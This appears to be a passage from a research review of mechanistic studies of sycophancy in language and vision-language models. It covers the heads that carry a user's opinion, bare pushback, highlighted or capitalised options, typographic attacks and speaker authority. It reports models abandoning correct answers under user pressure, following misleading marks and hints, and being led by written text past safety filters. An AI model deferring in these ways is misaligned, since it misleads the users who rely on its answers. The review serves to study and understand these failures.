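Suppose the user suggests oxygen in the first question and Mozart in the second. If a head carries "oxygen", moving its output to the second question should make "oxygen" a more likely answer. If it carries only a reference to something in the first prompt, the move should have little effect. In Llama, moving the outputs of answer retrieval heads substantially raised the probability of the transferred answer, while moving those of opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. The other two models showed the same contrast.

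The remaining fifth suggests that opinion heads also carry a little of the answer's content. Part of the contrast could also arise because an early signal passes through more layers before the output, while the prompt still contains a competing opinion. A more direct test would move an opinion head's output from one version of a question to another that lists the options in a different order. If the output encodes a position in the list, the model should choose whichever option is now in that position.

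A reference of this kind would fit the decision heads that Sun and colleagues described, which attend to one option and copy its identity. When they applied a decision head's copying weights to an option's average vector, the result pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the head's real output for that option (cosine above 0.99). Changing the answer therefore mostly requires changing which option the head attends to.

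The arguments in the persuasion study change the vectors at the options, while the opinion heads change the vector at the answer position. A long argument and a short opinion could therefore affect the same late heads through different early heads.

### Pushback without an answer

When a user only says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", there is no proposed answer for an opinion head to carry. In Llama, such challenges depended on largely different early heads than messages that proposed an answer (see the last row of the format table). For some of these heads, restoring their output from before the user's message helped bring back the right answer after a bare challenge but worked against it when the user had proposed an answer.

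Several of these *pushback heads* encode the model's original, correct answer after the challenge. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress this answer, which allows another to replace it. The patching results fit that conclusion, but the probes support it only weakly, because the original answer is also in the conversation and a head could encode it for other reasons. Mistral had a similar split between pushback and opinion heads. They could not test Gemma because it gave in on only 12 usable questions.

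In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) also studied bare challenges, using free-form answers to questions about common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each component to distinguish replies where the model gave in from those where it kept its answer, then steered the model away from giving in. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct first answer.

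| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering a small set of attention heads worked best, although a probe on Gemma's residual stream had reached 99.6% accuracy. High probe accuracy was evidently a poor guide to which interventions would change the behaviour. Replies in which the model gave in often began with an apology, so the probes may partly have learned to detect apologies.

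In Gemma, steering also raised the accuracy of the second answer from 42.6% to 53.6%. The published rates imply that slightly more than half of this gain came from the model correcting wrong first answers. A model that had only stopped reacting to the challenge would have kept its wrong answers too, so the steering must have had another effect.

The 32 heads in Gemma with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. Genadi and colleagues treat this as a correlation. The model may already have switched its answer by the time it apologises, so attention to the apology could be a consequence of the switch.

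Their results agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that a limited number of middle-layer heads matter for pushback. They can't confirm that these heads differ from opinion heads, because they include no condition in which the user proposes an answer, and head numbers don't correspond between models.

In the two-turn test from *Many Biases, One Circuit*, only the writers helped to reverse Llama-3.1-8B's retractions after a challenge. Pushback and opinions may therefore use different early heads but depend on some of the same writers.

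### The two circuits side by side

Gupta and colleagues name six heads of Llama-3.1-8B as readers or writers, and these fall on both sides of layer 17.

| Head | Label | Stage by layer | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 8 | Writer | Before retrieval | Among the top two, whichever cue type the ranking leaves out |
| Layer 15, head 11 | Writer | Before retrieval | Reverses many flips |
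| Layer 16, head 19 | Reader | Before retrieval | Almost none on its own |
| Layer 17, head 24 | Writer | Retrieval | Among the top two, whichever cue type the ranking leaves out |
| Layer 18, head 28 | Reader | Retrieval | Among the top eight |
| Layer 20, head 14 | Reader | Retrieval | Almost none on its own |

The strongest evidence for a single shared mechanism was that heads chosen without one cue type still reversed most of that cue's flips. The boundary at layer 17 weakens this evidence. Replacing the output of a retrieval head, such as head 24 of layer 17, with its output from the plain prompt supplies the original answer. This should help restore that answer whatever caused the change, even a swap of labels. Retrieval heads would therefore reverse these flips even if each cue entered the model through its own pathway.

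Head 8 of layer 15 is harder to explain this way. It is probably not a general retrieval head, because heads this early had almost no effect when only the labels changed, yet it matters for several types of cue. Chen and colleagues mark their opinion heads on heat maps but don't list them by number, so it is unclear from their text whether this head is one of them. If it is, "opinion head" is too narrow a name, and opinions share at least part of their input stage with cues that express no opinion.

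Other descriptions of the head disagree about its role. *Many Biases, One Circuit* classifies it as a writer, but *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* groups it with the readers and says that its role is still unresolved. In the predecessor model, Llama-3-8B, Sun and colleagues include the two heads with the same numbers as the layer-15 writers among their secondary decision heads. They didn't test a label-swapped prompt, so those two heads could be bringing in the argument instead of retrieving the answer.

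Head 8 of layer 15 also seems to contribute less than the main retrieval head. In the consistency-training study, Gupta and colleagues patched three heads of the original Llama model on 428 flips from six cue types. Together, head 8 of layer 15, head 24 of layer 17 and head 28 of layer 18 reversed 65% of the flips. Head 24 of layer 17 reversed 46% on its own, the other two together reversed 24%, and the best random set reversed 7%. Neither team reports patching head 8 of layer 15 alone for each cue type and for swapped labels, which would show whether it is a shared input.

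### No test with a checkmark

The six cue types in that patching test included the black square, so it is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the shared heads with a drawn mark. Gupta and colleagues give no separate figure for the square, but when they left out the square and the wrong few-shot examples, the share of flips reversed fell from 65.0% to 62.8%. The three heads must therefore have reversed more than 65% of the flips from those two cues combined.

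Most of these reversals could still have come from the wrong examples. The models also often began by answering the worked examples in these prompts, and the patching test reads only the first letter of the reply, so some of the counted flips may not have been answers to the real question.

Swapping attention patterns in layers 10 to 15 changed Tulu-3-8B's susceptibility to the square, which roughly indicates the depth at which the square acts. Opinions reach the answer position at a similar depth in Llama-3.1-8B, but the square and the opinion could still use different heads at that depth.

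None of these studies tested how a highlight, a checkmark or a metadata tag affects the opinion heads or the answer retrieval heads. Chen and colleagues used only one cue without a speaker, a bare "The answer is (B)", for a comparison with the base model, and this cue is still an assertion about the answer.

Their method could test a checkmark with one more prompt, in which a ✓ follows "(B) oxygen". The retrieval heads would almost certainly respond, since they respond to any change of letter. The informative measurements would come before layer 17:

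- If the mark changes only the vector at the marked option, patching the answer position should have no effect until layer 17, as with swapped labels.
- If separate heads carry the mark to the answer position, patching there should work earlier, but patching the opinion heads should not reverse the flips.
- If opinions and marks share their input stage, patching the opinion heads should reverse flips caused by the checkmark too.

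To rule out an effect of position, an experiment would have to put the opinion in the same place as the mark, as in "(B) oxygen (I think it's this one)".

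## Highlights, checkmarks and bold text

Models that read images allow a more direct test of marks than the black square does, because an experimenter can fill in a bubble or highlight an option on the question itself, without worked examples. Such marks shift the answers of many models, and some of the experiments also include a typed hint. But no study seems to have traced both a drawn mark and a stated opinion through the same model, so the evidence about mechanisms is still indirect.

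### Marking an option in a picture

A *vision-language model* combines a language model with an image encoder, which converts a picture into vectors that the language model processes alongside the text. Lim and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, turned multiple-choice questions into pictures and marked one option in each. For the atmosphere question, the model would see the four gases with B, oxygen, already marked. One test, vMMLU, had general-knowledge questions with four options, and the other, vSocialIQa, had questions about social situations with three. Each test had two formats:

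- vMMLU with a filled-in bubble beside the option and coloured text
- vMMLU with the option in twice the font size and no bubble or highlight
- vSocialIQa with a filled-in bubble and a yellow highlight
- vSocialIQa in the layout of a typical web page, with a light-blue highlight

The researchers marked each option in turn. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose an option when that option was marked, from the least affected option to the most.

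| Model | vMMLU | vSocialIQa, web page | vSocialIQa, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 to 45 | 23 to 43 | 22 to 41 |
| Claude Haiku | 4 to 21 | 6 to 15 | 42 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 to 24 | 6 to 13 | 9 to 17 |
| LLaVA | −2 to 1 | – | – |

The paper does not specify which format produced the vMMLU figures. All four models are now old, so the numbers matter mainly as the first measurements of the effect.

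When option C was highlighted in yellow, Claude Haiku chose C on every question. Its score fell from 76% to 44%, so C must have been the right answer to 44% of the questions.

These percentages are not flip rates, because the tables must include questions that Gemini got wrong. The abstract describes questions that the models first answered correctly, but Gemini scored 73% on the unmarked vMMLU pictures. The mark was also sometimes on the right option. Claude's percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions, and shifts of 4 to 7 points could be noise in a sample that small.

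Claude's sensitivity to the format is hard to explain, because the two vSocialIQa formats differ in the bubble, the colour and the page layout. Lim and Lee suggest that stronger visual emphasis has a stronger effect. But people also fill in bubbles to record answers on test sheets, so the yellow format may have implied that someone had chosen the answer, as well as adding colour. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini each shifted by similar amounts in the two formats.

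The web-page format is the closest to what an AI agent sees when it operates a website from screenshots, where some options are often preselected. Gemini's results suggest that such an agent could be biased towards the preselected option. The experiment does not cover a further risk on real forms, where a preselected option takes effect if the agent does nothing. An agent could therefore end up with the wrong option without having favoured it.

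### Larger type

Doubling the font size comes closest to testing prominence alone, because people record an answer by filling in a bubble but hardly ever by enlarging the text. In an earlier version of the paper, Lim and Lee remarked that a larger font does not explicitly suggest the user's intent.

GPT-4o-mini still gave each option a higher probability when that option was larger. Lim and Lee show this only as a plot, so it is hard to compare the effect's size with that of a bubble. LLaVA leaned towards option D almost regardless of which option they had emphasised.

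The GPT-4o-mini result is the study's best evidence for priming, but it has two other possible explanations. Larger type is easier to read in a picture of only 560 by 640 pixels. It also covers more of the picture. Image encoders typically cut a picture into small patches and produce a vector for each, so text at twice the size can fill about four times as many patches. The language model would then receive more vectors about that option, which is more like repeating the option than making it stand out.

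An experimenter could separate size from prominence by enlarging every option except B. Option B would then stand out but be the hardest to read. If models still shifted towards B, legibility and the number of patches could not explain the shift.

Names such as "agreeableness bias" and "visual sycophancy" imply that deference is the cause, but a filled-in bubble could also shift answers by priming the model or by serving as evidence of the correct answer. Lim and Lee did not vary who made the mark or tell the models that its position was random, so their results can't distinguish between these three explanations. A neutral name such as "mark following" would fit the data better.

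### Marks and typed hints in the same models

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested the same vision-language models with both stated opinions and marks that emphasised one option. Their 100 questions asked which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. Some prompts added the sentence "Hint: According to me, the answer is (B)", while others put asterisks around the letter of one option. They also drew a hint on the photograph or thickened the coloured box around one object.

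The accuracy gap, which measures a cue's effect, is accuracy when the cue points to the right answer minus accuracy when it points to the wrong one. If a model scored 90% with helpful asterisks and 60% with misleading ones, the gap would be 30 points. Many models had large gaps even when the prompt contained no biased worked examples, so whatever meaning the asterisks had must have come from training.

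Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step had smaller gaps than the others and more often acknowledged using a cue. Their reasoning mentioned explicit hints more often than marks, and typed cues more often than drawn ones. It almost never mentioned the thickness of a box. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, which would explain why a model might acknowledge a hint but not a thick line.

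Typed cues often produced replies that reasoned towards the right answer and then abruptly switched, while drawn cues did so less often. Perhaps a drawn mark influences how the model interprets the picture from the start, while a typed hint competes with a conclusion the model has already reached. The written reasoning is weak evidence for this, because it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

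The word "hint" also seems to have made the user's belief read as a request. One model said it was following the typed hint because it had been "instructed" to. Obedience could therefore account for some of the hint's effect.

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison to date. It tested four open models on questions about pictures, first without cues, then with misleading marks in the picture, and then with the same marks plus a misleading typed hint. The table includes only questions that a model answered correctly without cues, so the percentages are flip rates.

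| Task and model | Marks alone | Marks and typed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88% of 50 | 98% |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 17% of 48 | 50% |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 94% of 33 | 100% |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 83% of 18 | 89% |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% of 68 | 84% |
| Photographs, Qwen3.5-9B | 0% of 45 | 18% |
| Photographs, InternVL3.5-8B | 29% of 41 | 66% |
| Photographs, Gemma3-4B | 31% of 26 | 92% |

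The polygon questions asked for a shape's colour. The photographs came from COCO, a large image collection, with some colours changed. Marks alone flipped most polygon answers in three of the four models. Adding the typed hint flipped more answers in every row, including for Qwen3.5-9B on photographs, where the marks alone had no effect.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hint raised the flip rate by 56 points for photographs and 10 points for polygons, but the polygon rate had little room to rise. In log-odds, the hint added about 2.6 for photographs and 1.9 for polygons. The polygon figure is imprecise because the model resisted both cues on only one polygon question.

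These results don't show whether marks and typed hints share a mechanism. As Rahimiakbar and colleagues point out, adding the hint made the combined cue both stronger and more redundant. A second cue would increase flips whether it acted on the same components or on different ones. Flip rates for the typed hint alone would at least let an experimenter match the two cues for strength.

Uncertainty probably explains part of the large effect of marks on polygons. Without any cue, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right colour in 50 of 100 scenes. It was right in 91 when the marks pointed to the right option and in 4 when they pointed to a wrong one. A model that treats marks as evidence should rely on them more when it can't judge the picture well, but priming also shifts uncertain answers more easily.

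Warning the model that the hint might be wrong did not help much. In one version, the typed hint came from an earlier annotator and included such a warning, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B still followed the hint in 43 of 49 polygon scenes. If the model were weighing evidence sensibly, we would expect the warning to have some effect.

Newer commercial models also follow these cues on some tasks. Given both marks and a typed hint, GPT-6 Luna flipped on 12 of 34 polygon questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 on 15 of 36, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 20 of 42. On photographs, GPT-6 Luna never flipped and Claude Haiku 5.5 flipped on 2 of 49. Both flipped on 19 of just over 20 questions about artistic style and visual similarity. Those questions had only two options, so some of the initially correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which would be easy to overturn.

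In a separate experiment on photographs, Rahimiakbar and colleagues kept the misleading marks and hint but started Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reply with the answer it had given without cues, adding no reasoning. The model repeated this answer in all 50 cases, including the 12 in which the answer was wrong. An answer placed in the model's own reply can therefore override a drawn mark and a typed hint together, which is consistent with the strong effect of planted answers in text models.

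### Capitals, asterisks and tags in text

A text model receives capital letters as different tokens from lower-case ones. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the case of letters and measured where the models' attention went. Their benchmarks included multiple-choice science questions and reading comprehension. For the atmosphere question, they would write "(C) NITROGEN" and leave the rest unchanged.

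In Qwen2.5-7B, putting the answer in capitals raised the share of attention it received by about 2 percentage points. When the rest of the text was in lower case, accuracy also rose by 1.85 points. Capitals drew attention in all seven models that don't produce long reasoning before answering, and the average gain in accuracy reached almost 9 points in some conditions.

Dillitzer and colleagues emphasised the correct answer, so their results show a benefit rather than flips. A model that moves towards whatever is in capitals should also move towards a wrong option in capitals, but the study did not test this. Accuracy did fall when the context was in capitals and the correct answer was in lower case. In reading comprehension, capitals may help partly by making the relevant passage easier to locate, which is different from biasing a choice between options.

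Writing the correct answer in alternating case ("nItRoGeN") attracted even more attention than capitals did, about 2.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but it reduced accuracy, by as much as 14 points in Llama-3.1-8B. If standing out were enough to make a model choose an answer, alternating case should have helped at least as much as capitals.

There are two plausible reasons why it didn't. Alternating case breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, so the model may fail to recognise it. Writers also use capitals for emphasis, whereas alternating case has no such use in ordinary text. Only the second reason would mean that capitals do more than prime the model. Testing an unusual pattern that leaves the word intact, such as a row of random symbols before the option, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

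Capitals hardly affected reasoning models, mostly changing their accuracy by less than half a point. In four vision-language models, however, unusual case in the typed prompt drew attention away from the picture, especially in the two that reason before answering. Emphasis in typed text can therefore affect how much a model uses an image, even though it adds no information about the image.

Asterisks are closer to bold type in a typical prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested text-only models using worked examples in which a mark identified each correct answer, a design that resembles the black square. The marks had a moderate effect, smaller than that of cultural references and framing in the examples.

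Metadata can affect answers without any examples. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tested typed cues while hiding progressively more of the picture. Both explicit hints and a bare answer tag improved the models' scores, and GPT-4o benefited disproportionately from the tag. The paper attributes this to the model completing a familiar text pattern, which would be a form of priming. But a tag labelled "answer" could also look like part of an answer key, so the result does not rule out that the model treated the tag as evidence.

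### Circles and written words in CLIP

CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture, and many vision-language models, including LLaVA, use its image encoder. In 2023, Aleksandar Shtedritski and colleagues showed that drawing a red circle around an object makes CLIP match captions to that object while still taking account of the rest of the picture. The circle conveys no opinion, and CLIP has no user to please and no assistant training, so a mark can redirect a model's processing without deference.

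The red circle shows which part of the picture the caption is about, but it doesn't endorse a caption the way a highlight can endorse an answer. CLIP may have learned this use from its training data, since people draw red circles on pictures to point things out. The circle's effect on CLIP suggests that a highlight could influence the image encoder before the language model processes it.

Written words can mislead CLIP too. If someone writes "cat" across a picture of a dog, CLIP may label the picture a cat. Researchers call this a *typographic attack*. According to *Dyslexify* (2025), similar attacks can make vision-language models bypass their safety filters or pursue a different goal.

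*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) identifies the attention heads that carry information about written text and makes them attend less to the picture. Across five versions of CLIP and four benchmarks, this improved object recognition under attack by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1%. CLIP therefore seems to use partly separate heads to read words and recognise objects.

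The cue here is a word that names the wrong answer, so it is neither a non-verbal mark nor a user's opinion. The method could still help to separate the effects of the two. An experimenter could suppress the reading heads in a vision-language model built on CLIP, then show it one picture with "The answer is B" written on it and another with B highlighted. If only the written hint lost its effect, the highlight would have to enter the model through different heads. The answer options would need to be typed into the prompt, because a model with weakened reading heads might not be able to read them in the picture.

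### Typed opinions and blank pictures

Most research on sycophancy in vision-language models uses typed opinions. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, found that models agreed with users who contradicted the picture, across ten kinds of visual task. Their benchmark contains no drawn marks, so the study cannot show whether a mark would have the same effect.

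*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao et al., 2025) reports that misleading user instructions sway models more when the input is an image than when it is text. This may be because models are less certain about images than about text. Ordinary fine-tuning against misleading instructions made the models reject correct ones too, a trade-off that also arises in text models.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigate Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, applied seven kinds of written pressure to questions about medical images. Models that gave in to one kind tended to give in to others, and the researchers infer a shared compliance mechanism. This correlation is weak evidence for one, because a model that is generally unsure about medical images would be vulnerable to every kind of pressure. Adding a highlighted option as an eighth condition would test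 whether the correlation extends beyond social cues.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) separately tracks whether a model's reasoning adopts the user's suggestion and whether the model's description of the picture changes. Both measures would also be useful for studying marks, since a highlight could change what a model reports seeing without being mentioned in its reasoning.

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) uses "visual sycophancy" quite differently, for cases in which replacing a picture with a black image changed a model's output probabilities but the model still made up an answer. The study recorded whether nine models noticed the black image and whether they answered anyway. It involved no user pressure and no mark, so it tests neither kind of cue.

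Earlier versions of the paper put this share at 75.9% and argued that models preserved visual evidence but ignored it. The corrected version lowers the share to 28.1% and withdraws that argument. The original test compared the probability of the model's own reply with that of a fixed refusal. A model's own reply is nearly always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even if the reply is also a refusal. The test therefore classed Qwen3-VL-32B as sycophantic in 98.9% of cases, although the model made up an answer in only 1.1%.

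The study's probing results are still valid, but they support less than they first seemed to. In every model, a probe on the last text token distinguished black pictures from normal ones with at least 99% accuracy at its best layer. Yet the models made up answers at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%. The probe shows only that the model detects the missing picture, not that it has the information needed to answer correctly.

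### Where a mark and an opinion would meet

In most of these models, the picture comes before the typed text. Suppose the picture shows the atmosphere question with B highlighted, and the user then types "I think the answer is C."

1. The image encoder processes the highlight together with option B. The typed opinion has no effect at this stage.
2. The language model receives the image vectors first, so the opinion, which comes later, can't change how the image tokens represent the highlight.
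3. The words of the opinion come after the picture and can attend to it. These text tokens are the first place where information about the highlight and the opinion can combine.
4. The answer position can attend to both the picture and the opinion, so the two could also first combine there.

If the user types the opinion before the picture, the image tokens can incorporate the opinion. Some models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, instead add image information to the text through separate attention layers, so the opinion and the image information probably combine in the text tokens again.

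Experiments are needed to show how much happens at the text tokens. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention between parts of the input in four LLaVA models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preventing the question from attending to the picture in roughly the first five layers reduced the probability of the right answer by about 60%. Blocking the same attention around layer 10 reduced it by about 21% on four of the six tasks. In the middle layers, the answer position depended mainly on the question and took little information directly from the picture.

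*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) also supports the idea that information moves from the picture into the text. In the LLaVA models tested, the information that only the picture supplies declines over the layers, and by the final layer most of the information that predicts the answer is in the language stream.

These results suggest that information about a mark and an opinion could combine early, at the text tokens, and reach the answer position together. But *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that the route depends on the task. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers, and moved activations from one run to the other. When the model named objects, information went directly from the image tokens to the answer position. For spatial relations, such as whether one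 object was above another, it passed through the text tokens first.

When the prompt listed the possible answers, the text tokens also became important for naming objects. Most questions in this field list their options, so a mark may often affect the answer through the text tokens. This is less certain for pictures like those of Lim and Lee, where the options are part of the image and the typed text may contain little more than an instruction.

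Salazar and colleagues also show why blocking attention can mislead. Blocking the direct route from the picture to the answer position barely reduced accuracy on any task, even object naming, where the model normally uses that route. The information reached the answer position by the other route instead, much as backup heads can take over from removed ones. Patching avoids much of this problem because it tests which information the model uses while both routes are open.

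The same patching method could compare how a visual mark and a typed opinion shift a model's answer. An experimenter would run the same text with highlighted and unhighlighted versions of a picture, then swap activations between the runs at the image tokens, the text tokens and the answer position, one at a time in each layer. This would show at which layer the highlight's effect moves out of the image tokens, and whether it reaches the answer position directly or through the text tokens. Repeating the procedure with and without a typed opinion would show where the two effects begin to follow the same path. Patching individual heads after that point would test whether both effects share a final stage that produces the answer.

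So far, researchers have observed only the last part of the route by which marks change answers. Rahimiakbar and colleagues ran three models on 30 polygon scenes with misleading marks, took the activations at the final token of the prompt and inserted them while the model processed a separate text prompt. In the deepest layers tested, activations from marked pictures raised the probability of the wrong option by 38.5 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 8.3 in Qwen3.5-9B and 48.5 in InternVL3.5-8B, compared with activations from unmarked pictures. Inserting activations in earlier layers had no reliable effect.

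When the new prompt listed the colours in a different order, the activations sometimes shifted the answer toward the original letter rather than the original colour. They therefore seem to carry the choice of an option, as the decision heads in text models do. We would expect this if marks and opinions shared an answer stage, but the experiment used only marks and did not identify the heads involved. It also measured only the answer, so it would miss any earlier signal that carried the mark without yet favouring a letter.

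## Does it matter who or what gives the cue?

If a model defers to people, how often it changes its answer should depend on who states the opinion, how much that person knows and how sure they sound. If the model is only primed, "I think the answer is B" should change its answer equally often whoever says it, as long as B appears in the same place. Researchers can therefore test both explanations by changing the speaker and keeping the option the same.

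This test is complicated by the fact that a model that treats opinions as evidence should also give a professor's opinion more weight than a beginner's. To distinguish this from deference, an experimenter has to change something that matters socially but gives no evidence about the right answer, such as whether the professor is the user or someone else.

### Experts and beginners

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of about seven billion parameters on MMLU questions with a wrong opinion from the user. When the user said only "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's option on 63.7% of questions on average. This figure includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so it isn't a flip rate. In other prompts, the user also claimed to be at a beginner, intermediate or expert level. Within any one model, these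 claims changed agreement by no more than 4.4%.

On its own, this result favours priming. But Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that authority has a large effect in most models. Their prompts attributed a wrong answer either to the user ("I think the answer might be B") or to a Stanford professor. The table shows the flip rates when models answered directly and when they reasoned first.

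| Model | User, direct answer | Professor, direct answer | User, after reasoning | Professor, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 16% | 17% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 50% | 14% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 77% | 24% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 51% | 25% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38% | 84% | 8% | 21% |

Attributing the cue to a professor caused more flips than attributing it to the user in five of the six models, with or without reasoning. Both prompts name the same option, so repetition can't explain the difference. But a professor is also more likely to be right than an unknown user, so these models may be treating the cue as evidence instead of deferring to status.

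Both studies tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain why their results differ. The difference more likely comes from how they conveyed expertise. Wang's team had GPT-4o write users' self-introductions. Some are awkward ("As a Capable in Econometrics"), and some concern fields that MMLU doesn't cover, such as quantum computing. Expertise in quantum computing does little to make a user's answer to a history question more credible.

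Wang and colleagues argue that expertise has no effect because the models don't represent it. They averaged Llama's final-layer activations for each kind of prompt and compared the directions of the averages. The averages for the three levels of expertise pointed in nearly the same direction (cosines of at least 0.90), while the average for the plain opinion pointed almost exactly the opposite way (−0.955 or lower).

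This pattern could arise even if the model represented expertise well. The researchers seem to have calculated the cosines after a standard projection that subtracts the overall average. Suppose the plain opinion averages 10 on one axis and the three levels of expertise average 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the overall average of 3.25 gives 6.75, −1.25, −2.25 and −3.25. All three levels now point away from the plain opinion, although they are as far apart as before. The cosines may therefore show only that a prompt with a self-description differs from one without.

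### "I believe" and "they believe"

Grammatical person had a larger effect than expertise. Wang and colleagues rewrote the user's self-description and opinion in the third person, so that "I am a professor in computer science, and I believe" became a statement about what a professor believes. The first-person version produced more agreement in all seven models, by 13.6% on average.

This is good evidence for deference to the user. The stated expertise and the cued option stay the same, so neither repetition nor the speaker's reliability should make much difference. But the wording changes, and "I believe the right answer is B" is closer to how a model would phrase its own answer, which might make B easier to produce. An experimenter could check this by quoting someone else in the first person, as in "A professor told me, 'I believe the right answer is B.'"

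In Feng and colleagues' prompts, grammatical person and authority change together, because the user is always "I" and the professor is always a third party. If third-person wording weakens an opinion's effect, the professor's standing must matter even more than the table suggests. The wording and the professor's standing may have offset each other in Llama's direct answers, where the two prompts had nearly equal effects.

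Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens to find where an opinion takes effect. At each layer they scored every option as

(its logit − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit),

so that the favourite option scores 1 and the least likely scores 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores with and without an opinion diverged from about layer 16, and the opinion became dominant around layer 19.

They describe this as the opinion overriding what the model has learned, but the scores show that the model never develops a strong preference for the right answer when the prompt contains an opinion. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that an opinion reaches the answer position before any answer letter is readable there.

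First-person opinions also changed the output probabilities at the last layers more than third-person opinions did. This adds little to the behavioural result, because prompts that change more answers will produce larger differences at those layers, whatever the cause.

### A user who is almost certainly wrong

Users who disclaim all knowledge provide a strong test of the evidential explanation. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues had a user suggest a wrong option to Gemma-2-2b after admitting, "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong". The model still chose that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 84% after a plain opinion and 14% without a cue. The disclaimer therefore removed only 13 of the 70 percentage points that the plain opinion added. (These rates include questions that the model can't answer correctly on its own.)

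Someone who is almost certainly wrong provides evidence *against* the option they name. Suppose that such users are right 5% of the time and otherwise pick one of the three wrong options at random, each about 31.7% of the time. If a model gives oxygen a 10% chance and the user then suggests oxygen, the probability should fall to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.317) ≈ 1.7%.

Gemma moved strongly in the opposite direction, so it can't have been weighing the user's whole statement sensibly.

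Priming is the simplest explanation, since the cue still names an option close to the answer. But the model might also have learned to go along with any answer a user proposes, however tentatively. A model with only two billion parameters may also fail to connect the disclaimer with the option.

The drop from 84% to 71% may reflect the user's lower confidence, but with 80 questions each percentage is uncertain by about 8 to 10 points. Very forceful cues also make the speaker's effect hard to measure. In Tulu-3-8B, two of the three strongest wordings had flip rates of 98% to 100%, so a more authoritative speaker could hardly have caused more flips. Gupta and colleagues then wrote a milder series, which runs from a third party's passing guess to a plain opinion. But their main tests with it average over most of the wordings, which hides any effect of the speaker.

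### Reassurance and friendship

A request for reassurance adds social pressure but no evidence. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) wrote eight versions of each prompt and tested them on nine open models. One version was neutral. In five others, the user sounded confident, hedged, asked for validation, claimed that other people agreed, or expressed distress. Of the last two, one used a counter-framing and the other told the model to judge independently.

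The situations came from requests for advice, statements with unsupported assumptions, and online posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. For each situation, the researchers compared every pair of versions and recorded how often the model sided with the user in one but not the other. If the model sides with the user in k of the eight versions, its score is

k(8 − k) / 28.

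A model that agrees with the user in two versions scores 12/28, or 0.43, while a model that agrees in every version scores 0. The score therefore separates models that agree with everyone from models whose answers depend on how users present themselves.

Requests for validation and expressions of distress often increased agreement, while counter-framing and the instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it. Neither distress nor a wish for reassurance is evidence that the user is right, so deference is the better explanation for these increases. Hedging is harder to interpret. In several models, hedged versions of the statements with unsupported assumptions were among those that drew the most agreement, although a hedge should make an opinion less convincing.

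Priming in a looser sense is still possible, because a line that asks for validation contains agreeable language. The situations also mostly call for social judgement, so there is often no clearly correct answer to abandon. None of the eight versions contains an ambient cue, so the study can't compare personal and impersonal influences.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether it agreed with each side of 25 topics. When the prompt told the model that it was a friend in a casual conversation, it agreed with both sides of seven topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, with an average agreement of 93% on these topics. The model also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the opposite claim. Testing only one side would have made this stable preference look like sycophancy.

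Agreement fell to 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% with a prompt that told the model to answer as an expert. All three prompts contain the statement, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. The friend and expert prompts assign a role to the model, not the user, so the difference isn't evidence that the speaker's identity matters.

The prompts also differ in wording. Only the friend prompt introduces the statement with "I think" and asks for a genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis. Without that wording, the model might reject "Cats are better than dogs" because it reads the sentence as a factual claim with no basis.

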